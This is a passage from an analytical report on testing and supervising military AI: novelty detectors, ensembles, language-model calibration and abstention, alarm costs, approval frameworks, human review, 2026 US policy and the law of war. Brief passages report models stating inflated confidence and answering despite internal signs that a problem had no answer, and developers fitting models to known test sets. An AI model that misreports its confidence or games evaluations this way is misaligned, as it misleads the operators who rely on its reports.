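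The simplest novelty detector raises an alarm when the model's highest confidence falls below a threshold. It catches unfamiliar objects that fall between the known classes, but it misses the harvester because the model classifies it with 99.7% confidence.

The energy score tries to repair this by using the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

energy = −ln(sum of exp(score)).

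A real tank with scores of 12, 6 and 5 also gets 99.7% confidence, but its energy is about −12 and the harvester's is about −4. A threshold of −8 would separate them, but it would not flag the bulldozer, whose raw scores are large.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of score on 14 image networks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the networks also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images that showed several objects often received scores typical of unfamiliar ones, because more than one label was correct. An image of a tank parked beside a truck could cause the same false alarm.

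Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, relative to the normal spread of the training features. This can catch a strange object that gets a confident label, if the network has learned features that distinguish the object from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could detect dogs. The detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The network had learned features that tell cats from trucks, and dogs and cats look much alike on those features.

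Larger networks with more varied training are better at detecting unfamiliar images because they learn more features. But the features that reveal one kind of unfamiliar image often do not reveal another, and developers cannot choose the right ones without knowing which kinds the model will encounter.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, usually from different random starting values. Averaging them cancels some random errors, and disagreement between them can signal an unfamiliar input but cannot reveal a mistake they all share. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), a study with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested ensembles on radar images of vehicles. The networks had to recognise ten types and use the average strength of their features to reject types missing from their training.

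| Training data | AUROC, one network | AUROC, 25 networks | Known types identified, one network | Known types identified, 25 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 0.823 | 0.797 | 43% | 35% |
| Simulated and 250 real images | 0.912 | 0.952 | 86% | 92% |

The 25 networks trained only on simulations did worse than a single network, probably because they had all learned the same flaws. An army that lacks real images therefore cannot compensate with more computing power.

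Developers can also train a class for "anything else", but its examples have to resemble the unfamiliar objects the model will meet. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice. Adding harvesters to the class would probably help the recogniser reject tractors, but do little to help it reject a new missile launcher.

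### Tests on a batch of images

A detector can also compare a whole batch of new data with the training data, as the network-security tests described earlier do. Suppose a new camera shifts one feature by 0.3 standard deviations. No single image would look odd, but the average of 400 independent images varies by chance by only about 0.05 standard deviations (1 ÷ √400), so the shift would be easy to detect.

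The same test misses unfamiliar objects that appear in only a few images. If 2% of the 400 images contain a new vehicle that shifts the feature by three times its spread, the average moves by only 0.06 times the spread, which could easily be chance. Collecting a batch also takes time. A drone that sends one image a second needs almost seven minutes to collect 400, and longer if neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent. Even when the test detects a shift, it does not identify which images caused it.

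### Language models

A language model can state its confidence in words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each, including some that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing every answer with 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about level with a human tester at 0.105. Five models scored worse than such guessing would, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same generation, which is a concern for units that can run only small models.

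A model's confidence is least reliable on hard tasks, where it matters most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on these tasks and underconfident on the easiest. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the 87 valid problems but solved only 10.3% of them. Choosing problems by their high estimates tends to select overestimates, which may explain part of the gap.

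The ranking was still informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. An analyst could use such ratings to decide which translations to check first, but not to accept every translation rated above 90%.

Software can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, first groups answers that mean the same thing. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

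−sum over groups of p × ln(p).

Suppose a model translates the earlier convoy post ten times. If six versions mention boxes and four mention armoured vehicles, the entropy is 0.67, and an analyst should look at the original. If all ten mention boxes, the entropy is zero and the translation looks safe even though it is wrong.

Such repeated errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, on some question sets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated every time were wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic entropy detected varying errors well (AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92) but was about as good as guessing, or worse, for errors that stayed the same. The second result nearly follows from the definition of semantic entropy. The more worrying finding is that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

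A second model helps, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer on some questions, and Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them. But two models trained mostly on edited Russian might both translate "korobochka" as "box".

The remaining option is to train the model to abstain, or decline to answer. This worked poorly in 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions that were unanswerable, vague or based on false premises. Larger models were hardly better, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity often indicated that a problem had no solution, but the models answered anyway.

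Some models now abstain much more reliably on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 such questions that also measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest guessing rate as 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, so even a very small model can be cautious. But a model that refused every question would score 0%, so buyers also need to know how many questions a model gets right. A model that is cautious about obscure facts may not be cautious about a garbled intercept, which can look like an ordinary sentence.

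### What alarms cost the operators

Suppose a unit receives 10,000 drone images a day, of which 2% are outside its recognition model's domain. A novelty detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Images | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,150 | 7,850 |

Only about 9% of the alarms are true. Checking them all at 30 seconds each takes about 18 hours of work a day. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 2% of familiar images.

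Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more unfamiliar images. At the average performance Li and colleagues found, a detector that flags 5% of familiar images catches fewer than 40% of unfamiliar ones. The unit would get 490 false alarms and fewer than 80 true ones, and would miss more than 120 unfamiliar images.

If the unit then moves and 40% of its images are unfamiliar, the original detector raises 3,800 true alarms and 1,200 false ones. Three-quarters of the alarms are now true, but the analysts cannot check all 5,000. Even before anyone checks an image, the unit can tell from the increase in alarms, from 2,150 to 5,000, that conditions have changed.

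### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no others, would miss most of this recogniser's mistakes. Suppose the recogniser is right on 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones. On the first day it makes 490 errors on familiar images and 80 on unfamiliar ones, so the detector catches 14% of the errors. The detector also flags 120 images that the recogniser got right.

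A model can misclassify a familiar-looking input for many reasons. A truck at an awkward angle may look like a tank, and the captured tanks look exactly as they did before capture. The model may also correctly classify an unfamiliar input, such as a tank on snow whose outline is still clear.

Training a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can also make it worse at recognising familiar objects when their appearance changes. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated pictures. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by more than 10%. An army wants its recogniser to identify a tank in snow and to reject a harvester, but a single novelty score can help with one of these tasks and hinder the other.

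### What a system can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to plan what a system does immediately after an alert, how staff assess it and how they correct the cause. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote for the Pentagon, calls outlier detection important but leaves it out of scope. However, it asks evaluators to tell operators which conditions they tested. Operators can then compare those conditions with their own. If the evaluators used only desert images, for example, snow on the ground is reason enough to doubt the model.

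The system can abstain, which means giving no label or taking no action. In a simple model, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

harm of a wrong action ÷ (harm of a wrong action + loss from a missed chance).

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, the threshold for firing is 90% confidence. For a gun that defends a barracks against drones, missing an attack may be nine times as bad as wasting ammunition, which gives a threshold of 10%. The same level of confidence could therefore justify holding fire in one case and shooting in the other. This calculation leaves out legal duties, such as verifying that an object is a military target, and it needs calibrated probabilities. The recogniser in the 2021 Air Force test was 90% confident but 25% accurate, so it would have met the 90% threshold.

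Handing the decision to a person takes time and a working data link. An attack drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 72 seconds, and jamming may cut its video before anyone answers. The person may also have only the same blurred picture that the model had. An enemy can use cheap decoys to trigger extra alarms, and reviewing 1,000 of them at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours of analysts' time.

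Falling back on another sensor avoids the wait, but the second sensor needs its own trained model, adds weight and, if it is a radar, may give away the system's position. The system also needs a way to tell which sensor is more reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested drone detectors that used colour and infrared cameras. The infrared detector reported much the same uncertainty whether it had located a drone well or badly. The gap between the two cameras was similar for small and large drones, so the infrared camera's lower resolution did not explain it. A system that relied on whichever detector reported less uncertainty could therefore choose the less accurate one.

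The benefit of a second sensor also depends on whether it fails at the same time as the first. If each sensor misses 20% of drones independently, 4% escape both. If fog causes both to miss the same drones, 20% still escape.

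## Testing, approving and supervising systems before and during combat

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can warn operators only once a system is in use. Before then, an army has to find out where the system works, decide where to allow it and tell operators what the tests covered. A single overall accuracy score is not enough for any of these tasks.

### A stated operating range

Testing is easier if the developers first write down the conditions in which they claim the system works. For a vehicle recogniser, the list might include daylight, desert and farmland, a camera 500 to 2,000 metres up, and fifteen types of vehicle. For a speech recogniser, it would include the dialects and the kinds of radio. Evaluators can then compare the list with the training data and test the system against each item.

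In their 2021 principles for US defence evaluators, Brown and colleagues say someone other than the developer should run the tests. The developer is often a contractor with a strong motive to score well on whatever the evaluator measures. If the evaluator measures accuracy on a known test set, a model that has memorised the set can outscore one that generalises better. Brown and colleagues had seen many cases in which the defence community did not follow ordinary AI research practices.

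Test data lose their value once the developer has seen them. Brown and colleagues suggest that the evaluator run the finished model or use a completely new test set each time. The evaluator could also give the developer unlabelled inputs and score the answers, but this is riskier because the developer would learn which conditions the test covers and could adapt the model to them. Brown and colleagues also want developers to predict their model's score in advance. If a developer predicts 92% and the model scores 70%, it has probably fitted its training data too closely.

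### Holding back whole conditions

The radar experiments showed that a test on images picked at random from one collection can miss a steep fall in accuracy in new scenes. To detect it, evaluators have to keep a whole region, season, sensor or dialect out of training and test on it.

Suppose a collection covers five regions. The developers train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each region has been the test region once. The scores are 88%, 85%, 83%, 79% and 52%. The average, 77%, describes none of these regions well, and the 52% is the figure to investigate.

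These scores also give a rough idea of the risk in a sixth region. If all six regions were picked at random from the same pool, there would be a one in six chance that the system performs worst in the sixth. With 19 regions tested, the chance that it performs worst in the next one would drop to one in 20. More images from the same five regions would not change the one in six chance. The region where a war breaks out is not picked at random, so the real risk may be higher.

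Tests are more useful when evaluators change conditions both separately and together. If they change only the sensor, they learn how much a new sensor reduces performance. But a force that deploys abroad may face a new sensor, new terrain and new vehicles in the same week, and the combined drop in performance can be larger than the drop from any one change. The 2021 Air Force test changed several conditions at once, which made it realistic but left the cause of the failure unclear.

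Brown and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the size of a change, such as the amount of blur or the angle of rotation. They prefer a model whose accuracy declines slowly, even if it starts slightly lower. Evaluators can make such changes cheaply by altering stored data, for example by adding digital noise to a recorded sentence. Having a person repeat the sentence next to a running engine is more realistic but more expensive. The method is harder to apply to larger shifts, such as from desert to jungle or snow, because there is no agreed scale for how much these environments differ.

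### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an army wants to show that a system's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n independent trials without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So the army needs about 300 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Those 300 trials cover one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons and three sensors make 60 combinations, which would require 18,000 trials at 300 each. A team that can film 100 separate vehicles a day would need 180 days, spread across all four seasons.

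The rule also allows no errors in the 300 trials. If the system makes one error, evaluators need 473 trials to support the same claim, and 628 if it makes two. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one error in 300 trials, so it would fail in about 16 of the 60 combinations. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% in every combination would pass in about three of them by luck. Evaluators therefore need a plan for what to do after a failure, such as running more trials in that combination.

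An army could save money by spreading 300 trials over all 60 combinations of conditions, five in each. If the system makes no errors, its average error rate is probably below 1%. But if it is wrong 20% of the time in one combination, it still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five trials there, and the army would then approve it for those conditions.

A compromise is to test 20 combinations, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as snow with a thermal camera or desert with summer, occurs at least once. That takes 6,000 trials. This approach can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, for example when a thermal camera is used in the desert in summer, where the ground can be as warm as the vehicles.

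Few of the recognisers described so far come close to a 1% error rate in new conditions, so the practical aim for most is to measure accuracy in each combination. With 100 trials per combination, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way. Testing all 60 combinations would take 6,000 trials, enough for commanders to know that a system is right about 80% of the time in one place and 30% in another.

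All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, so 300 consecutive video frames of one truck would count as little more than one trial. Simulated trials cost little, but the gap between synthetic and real data limits what testers can learn from them.

A model should be tested again after each update, because retraining can damage abilities it had before. Repeating a test with stored images and labels takes little work, since a computer can rerun all 18,000 without anyone filming again. It takes longer when people have to judge the output. At two minutes each, checking 18,000 translations takes 600 hours. If evaluators check only the translations that differ from the previous version's, and a tenth of them do, it takes 60 hours. Stored tests also become less useful over time, because they contain no vehicles with newer camouflage and because developers who get a score after every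 update gradually learn what raises it.

### Readiness levels and approval

Defence departments commonly rate new equipment by technology readiness level, a scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in operations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A recognition system can reach level 7 after one successful demonstration of a prototype in an operational setting, then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also leaves out data quality and how well prepared the operators are.

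They propose that a system meet a minimum standard on five criteria before full deployment: alignment (it stays within its commanders' intent and orders), justified confidence (tests support the trust people place in it), governance (someone monitors it and can switch it off), data readiness and human readiness. For example, a drone's recogniser trained only on summer images would have low data readiness for winter. If the need is urgent, commanders could still use a system that falls short, but they would know about the shortfall, and the approval could forbid its use under specified conditions.

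Browne and Bailey do not set pass marks, and they admit that governance can turn into box-ticking and that judgements of human readiness can be subjective. Their winter example suggests that a system needs more than one rating. A recogniser that is ready for the desert in July may not be ready for it under snow, so an approval has to state the conditions as well as the readiness level.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, offer commanders a simpler set of questions about decision-support systems, under three headings:

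- **Scope:** what should people use the system for, and what should they not use it for?
- **Data:** do the training data support its conclusions?
- **Human and machine:** do the operators understand its output, and what can they and the system do together?

Under scope, they warn against using software built for one dialect of Arabic to judge the mood of the Middle East, and against assuming that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston will find them in Germany or Russia. They are also wary of language models sold as all-purpose assistants, because operators will try them on untested tasks. Under data, they contrast weather forecasts, which rest on enormous records and known physics, with forecasts of uprisings, which can draw on at most a few hundred past cases.

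The wording of a system's output affects how people assess it. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than predict a "90% chance of an uprising." An analyst could then ask how many cases there were and whether they came from similar countries.

Applying the framework to the earlier pipeline, which looks for convoys in Russian and Ukrainian posts, reveals specific gaps. The pipeline's scope might be reports of moving vehicles, but not forecasts of attacks. The data question is whether the training posts include soldiers' current slang, and the human question is whether analysts can see the original post or only an English translation. The framework cannot answer these questions, so it complements per-condition tests rather than replacing them.

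Probasco and colleagues also propose that armies qualify individual operators, certify whole units repeatedly, appoint AI safety officers and keep records of incidents. Commanders would adjust or withdraw permission to use a system as conditions change, much as they already do with rules of engagement. In CSIS's *Help Wanted*, Carol Kuntz similarly proposes that the defence secretary explicitly approve targeting and firing algorithms in the rules of engagement for each operation. In her example, which resembles that of the captured tanks, a system that recognises Russian tanks is unsafe to use when a coalition partner drives them. An officer who knew the coalition's equipment would see the problem immediately.

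### What a human reviewer can catch

Many armed forces rely on a person to catch the errors that testing misses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it conflicts with one's own judgement, weakens this safeguard. Probasco and colleagues call this bias well documented and expect it to be worst where a system combines more data than a person could.

A 2025 Air Force planning experiment called DASH-2 showed how hard it can be to review AI-generated plans. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that human staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's plans were viable, but he did not say how many were faulty. The faults were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather.

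If a planner needs five minutes to check each plan properly, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times the 16 minutes the staff took to write their three plans. The staff could check only the most promising plans, but they would need a way to choose them. If they check all ten in 16 minutes, they have about a minute and a half for each and could miss an error such as the wrong sensor, because the plan would still look complete.

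The result is weak evidence of how good such tools can become, because the software teams had only two weeks to build them. Claude expected later versions to make fewer errors. The Air Force reported that in DASH-1, a few months earlier, AI made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made.

Reviewers can catch an error only if they have information that reveals it. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and adding a second reviewer who sees the same screen does little to catch such errors. Access to the original recording or a recent image from another sensor can expose them.

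An army can measure how well review works by inserting known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten points. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, errors would remain in about 4% of cases after review. If reviewers under pressure catch only 10 of 100, errors remain in 9% of cases, even though a person has approved every one. The test should run at the pace of a real operation, since people who have a minute per case in an exercise may have ten seconds in a war. Review policies can also change quickly. Probasco and colleagues cite a report that Israel's targeting systems had extensive oversight before October 2023, but that afterwards staff "didn't go through them one by one".

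People can also make errors. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

Kreps proposes common rules for acting on a system's output. Operators could act at once on high-confidence identifications, review medium-confidence ones and collect more information on the rest. This would stop two allied units from treating the same output differently, but it would work only if the system's confidence were accurate, and in the Air Force test of 2021 it was not. Thresholds would have to be based on test results from the conditions in which the system is being used. Kreps also proposes recording the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence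 with every recommendation, which would help investigators find out which version failed and where.

### US policy in 2026

American policy has moved towards faster deployment. In an AI strategy signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It ordered its AI office to make it possible for users to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made that ability a primary criterion in future purchases. The strategy includes "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where blockers are to be eliminated, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

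The department will track how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Accuracy could count as part of that effect, but the strategy does not require results for each terrain, sensor or language. Heavy use would be poor evidence of accuracy, because people may keep using a tool when they cannot see its errors.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, also calls for faster adoption but gives more space to testing. It makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", which describes domain shift. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. It also calls for a plan that includes an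 AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

One clause relevant to retesting requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without such a rule, a vendor could replace a model and leave a unit relying on test results for the old one.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that many old barriers had to go, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys. In May it increased the number of frontier-model suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. It also missed its own July deadline for first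 demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has identified and work around it.

Parts of their criticism need correcting. The one-month deployment rule they attribute to the June memorandum comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. They also write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, but it assigns the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write test methods. It provides no money for carrying out the tests. Their figures for how often language models invent facts come from a 2025 benchmark, and some newer models guess much less. Their point about capacity still holds. If each of eight suppliers released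 one new model a quarter, evaluators would have 32 models a year to test, each within 30 days.

### The case for speed

Delaying a system also does harm, as armies have found before. Kreps gives the example of early laser-guided bombs, which worked well before they came into wide use. A tool can't protect anyone while it is still being tested, and when an enemy changes its camouflage and a model has to be retrained, slow approval lengthens the response time. On 30 September 2026 the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology, as Oliverio reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

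Some faults also appear only in use, as in Maven's first deployment. Developers of Ukraine's Delta, a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, sent out updates in days while units were fighting. Laboratory evaluators cannot anticipate every change an enemy will make, and the January strategy relies on this argument when it calls for feedback "within days not years".

An invented example shows what a short test can add. Guards at a base stop 40 of every 100 attacking drones without AI. With a new AI recogniser, they stop 60% in clear weather but only 30% in fog, because they wrongly trust it there. If 80 of the 100 drones come in clear weather, the guards stop 54 with the tool (48 + 6), so waiting six months for a complete test would let 14 more drones through per 100. If 80 come in fog, the guards stop only 36 (12 + 24), fewer than the 40 they would stop without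 it.

If a short test revealed the problem with fog, the base could use the tool at once and switch it off in fog, and would stop 56 drones in the first case and 44 in the second. The comparison also requires testing the guards without AI in both kinds of weather. A recogniser that is right 60% of the time may greatly help a unit with nothing else but hinder one whose analysts are right 84% of the time, unless it frees them to look at far more images.

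Learning in the field works only if somebody finds out what the right answer was. Guards soon know whether a drone got through. Analysts may never learn that a discarded post described a real convoy, and establishing who was in a building after a strike can take weeks. A wrong strike is also irreversible. The argument for early deployment is therefore much stronger for defending against drones or sorting documents than for choosing whom to attack.

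Where errors would have serious consequences, a unit can run a new model alongside its existing process without acting on the output. This gives the unit field data from the right terrain and sensor, and lets it compare the model's performance with that of its staff on the same cases. The unit has to wait until the trial ends to benefit from the model, but a few days may be enough to show that the model fails in local conditions.

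### What the law requires

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They must also take feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. These duties fall on people and states, and no rule sets an accuracy percentage for software.

Low error rates in a test do not by themselves satisfy the duty of distinction. If the trucks on the earlier supply road were civilian, a commander who attacked every vehicle the detector flagged there would mostly hit civilian trucks, whereas the same policy would mostly hit tanks at a front where half the vehicles were tanks.

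Which precautions are feasible therefore also depends on place. A commander with separate results for each condition knows that the software is weak in snow, and can wait for a second sensor or send the images to an analyst. An attack that relied on the software alone when a quick check was available would be hard to defend. A commander with only an average score may not realise that a check is needed. Those who approve a system without testing the relevant conditions, or who keep the results from its users, make it harder for commanders to meet their obligations. The duty to verify was central to the United Nations mission's finding on the Minab school.

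States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon under Article 36 to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A conventional shell behaves much the same everywhere, but a weapon that selects targets with a trained model may not, so reviewers need to know where the model works and may have to approve the weapon for some places and not others. It is less settled when a software update makes a weapon new enough to need another review. There seems to be a strong case for reviewing any update that changes which objects the weapon will attack, which would require monthly reviews if such updates were made every month.

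Under Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons last revised in 2023, a weapon system must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", according to the Department of War's summary. Operators must use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. But the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies only to weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets or translates calls may therefore fall outside it, although its errors can also lead to deaths. The June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued one.

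Congress may set its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, in sections that cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). A law that required human judgement, but not the time and independent information to exercise it, would leave that problem in place.

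Developers can test whether a language model knows the legal and ethical rules of combat, but a good score does not show that it will follow them in an operation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. Most of the models are now old, so current ones may do better. The questions state the facts, for example that an attack would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. In an operation, the system or its users have to establish those facts from images, intercepts and records. A model that knows the rule on proportionality will still apply it wrongly if its recogniser has missed the civilians.
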